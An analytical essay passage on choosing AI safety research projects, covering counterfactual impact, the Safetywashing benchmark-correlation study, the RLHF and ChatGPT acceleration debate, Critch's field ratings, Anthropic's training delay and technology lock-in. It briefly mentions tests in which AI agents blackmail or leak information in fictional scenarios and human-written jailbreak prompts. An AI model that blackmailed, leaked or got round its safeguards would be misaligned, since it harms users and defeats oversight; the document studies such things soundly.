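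A tool that other researchers use keeps some of its value even if another group would have built it later, because researchers can start using it sooner. Suppose the tool adds 0.4 units a year to the safety field's progress, or 2 units over the five years. If the other group would have finished it six months later, the team's contribution is half a year of that extra progress, or 0.2 units.

The same reasoning applies to the harm. Suppose the project also produces a training trick that cuts the time remaining until human-level AI by 4%, or 0.2 years out of five. If others would have found the trick six months later, the team is responsible for only 4% of half a year, which is 0.02 years, or about a week. That counts as 0.2 units of harm.

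| What others would have found six months later | Safety gain | Cost of acceleration | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the safety tool | 0.2 | 2 | −1.8 |
| Only the training trick | 2 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Researchers often defend a risky project by saying that somebody else would have done it. On these numbers, that is a good defence only if somebody else would have come up with the trick but not the tool. If they would have come up with both, the project matters less.

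Getting a safety finding six months earlier matters more if human-level AI is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a finding that others would have made six months later might have come too late to be useful, so the team could count its full value as the project's contribution.

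### What the model leaves out

Delaying human-level AI can also do harm, because people may die of diseases that AI could have cured, and other dangers continue in the meantime. The model leaves this harm out. If a year of delay does d units of harm, the formula becomes S − (r − d) × t. With d = 4, the project breaks even at four months instead of ten weeks. Someone who thinks d is larger than r should want to speed AI up even if the project contributes nothing to safety.

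Not doing the project scores zero, so a project with a negative score is worse than leaving the grant unspent. A positive score doesn't justify a project by itself, because the team might have a better use for the two years. The team could also do the work and then reduce t by being careful about what it publishes.

Using a single number r is also an oversimplification. Safety researchers may learn much more in the last year before human-level AI than they do now, because they'll have more dangerous systems to study and better AI to help them. Units of knowledge also don't simply add up, since a second way to catch the same failure is worth less than the first, and a guarantee with one missing step may be worth nothing until someone supplies that step.

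Finally, t is uncertain, and its average can be very different from its most likely value. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of bringing human-level AI forward by 0.05 years and a 5% chance of bringing it forward by three years. The project will almost certainly look harmless, but its average effect is 0.1975 years, which cancels nearly all of the 2 units the project adds.

### Whether safety tests measure anything besides capability

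Nobody can measure S directly, but researchers often cite a better score on a safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, as evidence of it. The score might have risen anyway because models were becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to find out how often this happens. The title means presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

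Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on twelve tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The results covered 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. They then put all the tests on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its result on that combination.

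A single number described the models quite well, because a model that does well on one test of ability usually does well on the others. It captured about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. On this measure, a small Qwen chat model scored −7.56 and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then compared the chat models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. Correlations could range from −100%, for reversed rankings, to 100%, for identical ones. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety test that correlates about that strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

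| What the test is about | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Handling questions chosen to fool earlier models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
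| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests had high correlations. A company could improve its results on those just by training a larger model, then call the improvement safety work. Ren and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind used one set of bias questions as a safety measure, although the people who wrote the questions had meant them only as a comparison for a harder set. Grant applicants face a similar temptation, since a funder who cares about safety may pay for capability work labeled as safety.

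Tests of whether models know what is right gave very different results from tests of whether they act on it. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that the same difference will hold for a new test without measuring it, because plausible arguments had often misled people about which tests were independent of capability.

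The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence is overconfident. But the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, because it also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

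### What a correlation can't tell a researcher

A safety test can have a low correlation with capability and still be useless. Random scores, for example, would probably have almost no correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that one can learn little about a test's quality from a low correlation. A strong negative correlation can also mislead. WMDP measures dangerous knowledge and reverses the score, so a model that knows more biology will usually do worse. It may therefore measure capability even more closely than ETHICS does, but with the sign reversed.

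A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve as models do, so a small team should probably work on something else, even if the property is important. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on problems that will persist or get worse with scale. That advice favours the readability proposal, because OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

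*Safetywashing* sometimes refers to a benchmark's "slope" as well as its correlation. In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes *Safetywashing*, the commenter nostalgebraist complained that it never defines "slope". The distinction between slope and correlation is still useful. If the weakest model scores 80 on a safety test, the strongest scores 82 and the rest fall in order between them, the correlation with capability is 100% but the slope is small. A technique that raised a model's score to 95 would plainly have done something that greater capability had not.

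Later studies mostly support the claim that capability doesn't automatically bring safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It adds that safety training had reduced agents' vulnerability by more than greater capability would predict.

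However, these correlations can change a lot with the models and measures that researchers use. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The correlation between two of the tests was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but +0.02 with 18 models. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at seven, they might have reported a trade-off that was probably a coincidence.

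They also found that models with more general knowledge tended to do better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but the data were too uncertain to establish that the relationship had changed.

In R-Judge, one of the four tests, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that gave enough usable answers. In AgentHarm, another of the tests, a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on it, though it was one of the weakest of the 18 models in general knowledge. Incompetence may account for part of its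 score, so a memory method that made such a model more competent could make it look less safe without changing its aims.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar general knowledge had different safety scores depending on which company developed them. This is what one would expect if the companies' safety work affected the scores in ways that scale alone did not, but it doesn't prove that the work caused the differences.

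None of these correlations measures how much a project speeds up AI. Jailbreak resistance was fairly independent of capability in *Safetywashing*, but a method that made models reliably refuse dangerous requests could also make them much easier to sell, which would bring in more investment and perhaps speed up progress. People have argued at length about whether training from human feedback had this kind of effect.

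### Human feedback and the success of ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would be a first step towards aligning much more capable systems. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

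Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published shortly after ChatGPT became popular. He argued that researchers could hardly study how human feedback fails until somebody had made it work. For example, people may reward an answer that looks good but is wrong, and a model may learn to exploit their mistakes. He also argued that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, would need many of the same technical ingredients, and that the work taught researchers how to turn alignment ideas into working systems.

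Christiano accepted that RLHF made AI more useful and so probably brought powerful AI closer. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is just over three days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but outside the top ten.

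A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger, arguing that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was like adding $10 billion of investment in AI capability. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success, calling it the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other capability-focused lab had built its own RLHF system, so the industry might not have adopted RLHF soon otherwise.

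Christiano replied that ChatGPT had become popular because it was easy for anyone to talk to, and because few people had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. The critic turned out to be counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total investment in AI. Christiano was then willing to accept the $10 billion as an increase of 2% to 5%, which he guessed might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in total.

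The critic expected the new money to speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by this factor gives three to ten weeks. With r = 10, speeding up AGI by ten weeks loses nearly 2 units of safety knowledge, compared with less than 0.1 for Christiano's few days. But the ten weeks is for ChatGPT as a whole, so only part of it is due to RLHF, and Christiano's own share is smaller still.

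Microsoft's chatbot Sydney provided some evidence soon afterwards. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations instead of using RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". If the guess was right, imitation was a poorer substitute for RLHF than Christiano had supposed. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and the critic raised their estimate of its impact by half. But its popularity also fits Christiano's explanation that the public had underestimated existing models and was bound to notice them eventually.

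In response to Christiano's defence, another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work should have done little good as well as little harm. The reply in the thread was that most science consists of doing things sooner, and that doing them in a different way matters too. This is fair, but it applies to capability as well as safety, as in the last row of the table above. For the early work to have been good on balance, the extra time must have helped safety researchers more than it helped companies. It may well have, because in 2017 few companies had a use for a model that followed human preferences, while researchers who wanted to study human feedback could start learning from the work immediately.

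The critics seem right that RLHF mattered commercially, and Christiano seems right that companies would have come to it within a few years. The dispute is still hard to settle because nearly all its numbers concern acceleration, and nobody gave a comparable figure for what safety researchers had learned. To avoid a similar argument about their own work, the ten researchers should write down before they start which safety questions they expect to answer, and which of those a company would soon answer anyway for commercial reasons.

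### Critch's ratings

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten existing fields instead of individual projects. He scored each field out of ten for how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing a disaster comparable to human extinction. He also scored how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

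| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
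| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness and preference learning, which includes RLHF, surprisingly come last, even though many people would call both safety research. Critch objects to robustness research because companies need robustness before they can sell anything. Suppose a company will release a delivery robot once 99% of its deliveries succeed. Better robustness research lets the company release the robot sooner, but the released robot still fails once in every hundred deliveries. In the simple model, t goes up and S hardly changes.

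Christiano disagreed in the comments. He thought a company would weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so research that made reliability easier to achieve would lead to robots that were somewhat more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability is the main factor in real decisions about when to release a product. Either could be right, depending on the industry. A hospital would probably insist on a fixed standard of reliability, while a company selling a chatbot might accept more errors for faster answers.

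Critch rates preference learning low partly because he doubts that aligning each AI system with its own user would make society as a whole safer. A million people with loyal and powerful AI systems might get into conflicts faster than anyone could manage them. Christiano answered that a more direct reason to work on alignment is that giving developers better control over what their systems try to do makes those systems less likely to pursue something nobody wants.

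Critch gives work on several agents at once a score of only 2, although it might seem to address his worry. He expects companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Teaching those machines to cooperate could prevent destructive conflicts, but it could also help them work together in ways that leave people out.

The theory of agents gets only 3 because people could misuse it, although Critch gives it 8 for educational value, the highest score in that category. He explains that fundamentals matter because if society repeats some operation with AI a million times, each repetition has to be 99.99994% likely to be safe for even a 55% chance that nothing goes wrong.

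Accountability, interpretability and fairness score highly because Critch thinks governments rarely require something that companies can plausibly call impossible. If the necessary technique is ten years away, a company can say so and the demand fades, but that excuse is much harder to use once researchers have published a working version. Computational social choice, the study of methods for combining many people's preferences into a decision, scores 7 because Critch expects the public to start demanding such methods.

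Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that a demand can be popular and still do harm. Established companies sometimes persuade regulators to write rules that mainly keep out new competitors, and showing that those rules are feasible does not make anyone safer. So researchers would have to judge each demand before helping to make it practical.

By Critch's argument, the readability project has a benefit that a benchmark wouldn't measure. If the team showed that a strong model could keep its reasoning readable with few drawbacks, a regulator could reasonably ask every developer to do the same. The memory method is more like robustness research, because customers want agents that adapt to changing conditions and companies will pay to develop them.

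The neglect scores also give rough counterfactual estimates. Preference learning's score fell from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, so Christiano started when the field was still fairly neglected, and someone who joined in 2020 would probably have made less difference. The score for interpretability, Critch's joint favourite, was expected to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, so newcomers to that field would also make less difference each year.

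### Six weeks at Anthropic

A large company can also affect when human-level AI arrives by slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company's being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

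The delay's effect looks much smaller for the whole field. Using its own model, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so it can keep finding improvements while it waits.

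With r = 10, two and a half days is worth about 0.07 units of safety knowledge. The extra time the delay gives other safety researchers therefore does little good. Most of the delay's value has to come from what Anthropic does in those six weeks, such as making its models harder to steal or fixing a flaw in their training.

A shorter delay can achieve more if the company repeats it. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improved model, it would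 postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at superintelligence instead and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their figures are not independent evidence for that model. All of these estimates are uncertain and depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will take over AI research.

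A team of ten could have a larger effect than the small one estimated for Anthropic, because any developer can use a published method, whereas Anthropic's delay holds back one training run at one company. If human-level AI was five years away and the memory method cut that time by just 1%, it would arrive 18 days sooner, which is about seven times the effect of Anthropic's delay, in the opposite direction. That speedup would subtract 0.5 units in the simple model, so the team's findings about limiting what an agent can learn would need to add at least that much to offset it.

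## Whether one group's choice can change the field's direction

A research project can speed up the arrival of human-level AI without changing what kind of AI arrives. A team that picks a safer line of research usually hopes to change the kind too, which is possible only if the field could develop in more than one direction. If every developer will end up with the same design whatever the team does, the team would do better to make that design safer than to promote a different one.

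Economists have debated the same question about older technologies. A technology can become dominant because it is better, but some may have done so because they were slightly ahead at the right time.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) uses a simple model to show how an early lead can decide which of two new technologies, A and B, replaces an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order. Their old equipment has just worn out, so they can't wait, and they pick whichever technology is worth more to them at the time. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from its users how to improve it.

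Suppose the natural preference is worth 2 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. If A has 45 adopters and B has 30, A's lead of 15 is worth 1.5 units, and someone who naturally prefers B will still choose B. If A has 45 and B has only 20, the lead of 25 is worth 2.5 units, so even that person chooses A. The lead that exactly cancels the preference is

2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

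Beyond a lead of 20, everyone picks the leading technology, and each new adopter extends its lead. This is lock-in.

Until then, each adopter moves A's lead up or down by one with equal probability. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that the lead will eventually cross one of the two limits. With these numbers, that takes a little over 400 adopters on average. The chance that A wins is roughly (20 + A's lead) ÷ 40, which is 50% at the start, about 62% with a lead of 5 and 75% with a lead of 10.

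One adopter can therefore affect the outcome a little, but only early on. If the first adopter prefers A but chooses B, B's chance of winning rises by about five percentage points. The same choice after lock-in has no effect.

Subsidies follow the same pattern. A subsidy of 0.5 units for everyone who chooses B, starting with the first adopter, raises B's chance from 50% to about 62%. If the government waits until A leads by 50 adopters, people who prefer B now get 3 units more from A, so a subsidy of 0.5 or even 2.5 units changes nobody's choice. A subsidy slightly above 3 units would win those people back, and one above 7 would win everybody and eventually drive A out. Both thresholds rise by 0.1 with every new adopter of A. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should help it at the outset, or when the contest is close to being decided.

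Lock-in depends on a technology becoming more valuable as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the best sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if each eventually stops improving with use. A dominant AI design, however, keeps gaining software, trained staff and published improvements that a rival design lacks. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. For example, investors who expect language models to win will fund them, which makes that outcome more likely.

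### Whether the owner of a better technology can prevent lock-in

In Arthur's best-known example, a worse technology wins. Technology A is worth 10 units to its first adopter and gains 1 unit for every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 units but gains 3 for every ten. With a hundred adopters, A would be worth 20 units and B 34. The first adopter picks A because 10 is more than 4, and everyone after that also picks A because its value keeps rising while B's stays at 4.

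The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think this rarely happens in real markets. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they point out that somebody may own technology B, perhaps through a patent, and can pay people to adopt it early. If values rise evenly, the owner has to offer the first adopter 6 units, the second 5.7, and so on. After the owner has paid twenty adopters a total of about 63 units, others will choose B without being paid. A hundred adopters would get 390 units more in total from B than from A, so the owner could easily recover the 63. The owner of A could make counter-offers but would have less to gain from winning.

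Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the usual historical examples. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they argue that VHS beat Sony's Betamax because its larger cassette could record for longer. Many people believe instead that Betamax was the better video format and that VHS won through luck and marketing. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Betamax had the early lead. Sony had sold its machines in America for almost two years when RCA began selling VHS recorders in 1977, and VHS outsold Betamax within months.

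This argument applies poorly to AI safety, though it is a good one about video recorders. The owner of B can afford to pay early adopters because later customers will pay for what makes B better. If B is better mainly because it is less likely to cause a catastrophe, most of the people it protects will never buy it. Its owner can't charge them, so it may have no way to recover the 63 units. A government or a charity would have to pay instead. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about lock-in outside markets.

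### Why light water came to dominate nuclear power

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applies Arthur's theory to a technology with much larger consequences. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which, according to Cowan, people consider inferior to other designs. Cowan attributes their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development.

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. As *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains, water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium and a fairly small core. Neither requirement was a drawback in a submarine, where space was short and the military could supply the fuel. Admiral Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor project, commissioned a water-cooled and a sodium-cooled design, and the water-cooled one proved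 more reliable. It powered the submarine *Nautilus* in 1955.

President Eisenhower had meanwhile committed the United States to civilian nuclear power, and the quickest way to provide it was to put a naval reactor on land. The Shippingport power station opened in 1957. It was wholly uneconomic, but it established Westinghouse, the company behind it, as a supplier. By the 1960s Westinghouse was exporting civilian reactors to Europe. The government paid for much of the early learning. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, and it spent around 40% of its research budget on power reactors.

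In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Countries that worked separately also built different reactors. Britain lost access to American nuclear technology in 1946 and had no enrichment plant when it designed its first reactors, so it used natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons. Canada developed a reactor that also runs on natural uranium but uses heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons.

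The weakest part of Cowan's case is the claim that light water was inferior. In the late 1960s Britain chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over the American design, and *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* reports that the critic Henderson called this one of the British government's biggest policy errors. If gas cooling was better, Britain's choice should have turned out well. Cowan's defenders can answer that light water was already years ahead by then, and that a gas-cooled reactor might have done better with equal investment. That may be true, but it makes Cowan's claim nearly impossible to test. Reactors cooled by liquid metal failed commercially despite strong support in several countries, and a British prototype in Scotland never reached half its intended output.

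Arthur's model requires reactors to improve with experience, and it is also unclear whether they did. France built light-water reactors under central control and to standard designs, yet *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* found that they became substantially more expensive to build. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* argues that such studies overestimated the increase, and that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. So experience probably helped light-water reactors, but less than a simple account of lock-in suggests.

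The reactor history is good evidence that one early customer's needs can influence a whole industry, but much weaker evidence that the world missed a better reactor. Even if it did, the people who chose light water may have had no way of knowing. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish regrettable choices like that from errors that people could have avoided with what they knew at the time. A safety researcher who wants to prevent lock-in has to recognise the better design while the field can still adopt it, and people working on reactors in 1955 might not have been able to do that.

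### The narrowing of AI research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of a similar process in AI. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 from a large online preprint archive. They took the AI papers from the archive's four main AI categories, then added papers from other fields that used unusually many of the same technical terms. They used an algorithm to group words that tend to appear together into 750 topics, removed 193 that were too common to be informative, and traced how research was spread over the rest.

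They measured diversity in three ways, because a field can be diverse in one respect and narrow in another. The first is how evenly papers are spread over topics. It includes an index that adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher score means research is more concentrated. Ten equally popular topics score 0.10, but if one has 55% of the papers and the others have 5% each, the score is about 0.33. The second is only how different the topics are from one another, so a few eccentric papers can keep it high. The third combines the first two.

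Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though the number of papers was growing so fast that about 60% of them had appeared after 2018. They also found that research involving companies was less diverse than academic research, and more influential as measured by citations and collaborations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, AI ethics and health.

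Stagnation is a milder finding than "narrowing" suggests. If a method's share of a field halves while the field grows tenfold, the method still has five times as many papers as before. On the other hand, a count of topics could miss a narrowing of methods, because a paper on translation and a paper on recognising photographs might both use the same kind of network. Companies can also keep their applied research secret, and Klinger and colleagues expect that including it would have made AI research look less diverse.

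Their data stop more than two years before ChatGPT, and events since then offer some support for both answers. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at run time, in September 2024. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and had published a description of its training. The leading developers now all sell models of this kind. But funders have also backed other approaches, such as Astera's brain-inspired AI and Bengio's Scientist AI.

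Most AI researchers were building on current approaches in 2025, even though most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling them up would be enough. An economic model by Daron Acemoglu, which Klinger and colleagues discuss, may explain this. Everyone may benefit if someone keeps working on an alternative, but that person gets only a small part of the benefit. A young researcher with doubts about language models can still have a more successful career by publishing on them.

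### Hardware and the choice of ideas

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that an idea can win because it suits the available computers, which she called the "hardware lottery". As Klinger and colleagues summarise the argument, many of the main ideas behind deep learning were known by the 1980s but had to wait for suitable data, software and hardware. The hardware included graphics chips developed for video games, which happened to be good at the calculations that neural networks need. Early success attracted investment in more data and better computers, which made deep learning more successful still.

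If video games had needed a different kind of calculation, another method might have taken the lead. But an idea can also survive a long period of unsuitable hardware. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades, then took the lead once the hardware improved.

Hardware no longer suits neural networks by accident, because companies now spend enormous sums on chips designed for them. A ten-person team has no realistic way to change that. A safer design that runs badly on those chips would start at a disadvantage regardless of its merits. The team can avoid this by choosing among designs that run well on existing chips. Both the readability method and a memory that stores lessons as text would qualify.

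### The argument that all developers will converge

Many people think no one can control the field's direction. AI developers buy similar chips, read the same papers, hire one another's staff and sell to customers who compare models on the same tests. A method that makes models much better or cheaper does so for every developer. General methods that can use more computing power have usually outperformed the alternatives in the end, as Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson", and computing power is still growing quickly.

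Arthur's model supports this view surprisingly well. If every adopter naturally prefers A, A is certain to win, whatever happens early on. Even a slight imbalance has almost the same effect. If 55% of adopters naturally prefer A and 45% prefer B, with the other numbers as before, the same formula for gamblers, adjusted for a biased coin, gives A a 98% chance of winning. B would need a head start of about 17 adopters to have an even chance, and a lead of 20 is nearly enough for lock-in.

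Competition also makes a small disadvantage grow. Suppose a safer design puts a company about four months behind its rivals, as avoiding loops might. Some customers leave, so the company has less money for its next model. If its budget shrinks by 30% a year relative to its rivals' while effective computing power grows tenfold a year, it will be nine or ten months behind after three years. At some point its managers will switch to the riskier design or lose their influence over the field. If they expect this, they have little reason to adopt the safer design.

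A safer design may not help much even if it survives, because safety may depend mostly on the riskiest of the leading systems. A hospital might pay extra for an AI system whose reasoning its doctors can read, but that would not protect anyone from a more powerful system that another company had built more cheaply without readable reasoning.

AI's history also supports the sceptics. Programs that followed rules written by human experts had money, customers and prestige in the 1980s, and researchers still abandoned them for machine learning. A dominant approach has not been very hard to displace with a better one. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that language models are permanent, but it suggests that whatever replaces them will do so because it performs better.

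### Making the safer design competitive

The best reply is to accept most of this. Developers will adopt what works best, so a group that wants them to use a safer design should make it work nearly as well as its rivals before developers commit to one of those. Suppose the group can improve B by a fixed amount for everyone, starting with the first adopter. The table shows B's approximate chance of winning when 55% of adopters naturally prefer A.

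| Improvement to B | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 unit | 13% |
| 1.5 units | 34% |
| More than 2 units | 100% |

Closing the gap completely is decisive, but closing half of it has little effect. The table also suggests that a team of ten could have a large effect by making a safer design cheaper or better, because that changes the choice every other developer faces. If the team only uses the design, it is one small adopter among much larger ones.

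Programming languages provide a real example. Programs written in C can accidentally write outside the memory they have reserved, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades. Safer languages existed, but most ran too slowly for an operating system. Rust, which Graydon Hoare started as a personal project in 2006, prevents most of these errors and runs about as fast as C. Linux kernel developers have accepted Rust code since 2022, but most of the kernel is still in C because rewriting tens of millions of lines is a huge job. A safe language as fast as C could have prevented far more harm if it had been available in the 1980s.

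Reinforcement learning from human feedback also spread because it made models more useful, so nobody had to persuade companies to accept a worse product. But companies would probably have adopted it before long anyway, which makes it a weaker example of one group changing the field's direction.

The reply is weakest where safety and performance conflict directly, as they do with looped transformers. To remove the performance disadvantage of readable reasoning, a team would have to find efficiency gains that only the readable design can use. More careful programming alone can't do this, and improvements that help both designs equally leave the gap unchanged.

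One group can more easily influence choices that make little difference to performance. Developers may all converge on transformers and still differ in how they store an agent's memories or what they reward during training. If two memory formats work about equally well, the one that gains an early lead could become the standard, much as in Arthur's original example.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

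If developers who could not see one another's work kept arriving at the same method, that would be strong evidence that the method was hard to avoid. Britain, Canada and the United States built different kinds of early reactor, but they also had different materials, so the differences reflect their circumstances more than anybody's free choice. DeepSeek's R1 is poor evidence of independent discovery, because DeepSeek already knew from OpenAI's model that run-time reasoning worked. It does show how fast a good method can spread, even to a company that American export rules had kept from buying the best chips. Better evidence might come from comparing the dated internal records of rival companies to see how often two of them had found the same unpublished technique.

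The other side would gain support if a safer design survived despite needing more computing power. Looped transformers offer a chance to observe this. If loops save as much computing power as published studies suggest, a developer that refuses to use them is at a real disadvantage. If several leading developers were still refusing in 2028, without any law that required it, and had kept their customers, it would be hard to maintain that competition eliminates every safer but weaker design. If they had all switched to loops within a year of Astra's release, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Someone would first have to measure the saving in large models, because refusing to use loops would prove nothing if the saving were negligible.

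Researchers could also compare competing methods that performed about equally well when they were new. If the winners usually had early funding or convenient software, a small push at the right time can matter. Early support probably made little difference if the winners were usually the methods that later improved fastest with more computing power. The comparison should include methods that failed, since people mostly tell stories about surprising winners.

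The evidence so far supports the sceptics when the difference in performance is large, but doesn't settle the question when it is small. The ten researchers therefore have reason to find out early how much worse their safer options perform. They could build two versions of the memory method, one that stores lessons as text and one that changes the network's parameters, and compare them on the same tasks with models of several sizes. If the text version is nearly as good and the gap does not grow with model size, they have a realistic chance of making it the version that others build on. If it falls further behind as models get larger, other developers will probably abandon it, and the team should work on making parameter changes easier to inspect and undo.

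## Dividing effort, deciding what to publish, and knowing when to stop

A team has good reason to work on a safer design that performs nearly as well as its rivals. But if every team worked on that design and all had misjudged it in the same way, nobody would have an alternative ready. So a team also has to consider what the others are working on.

### Kitcher's case for dividing the work

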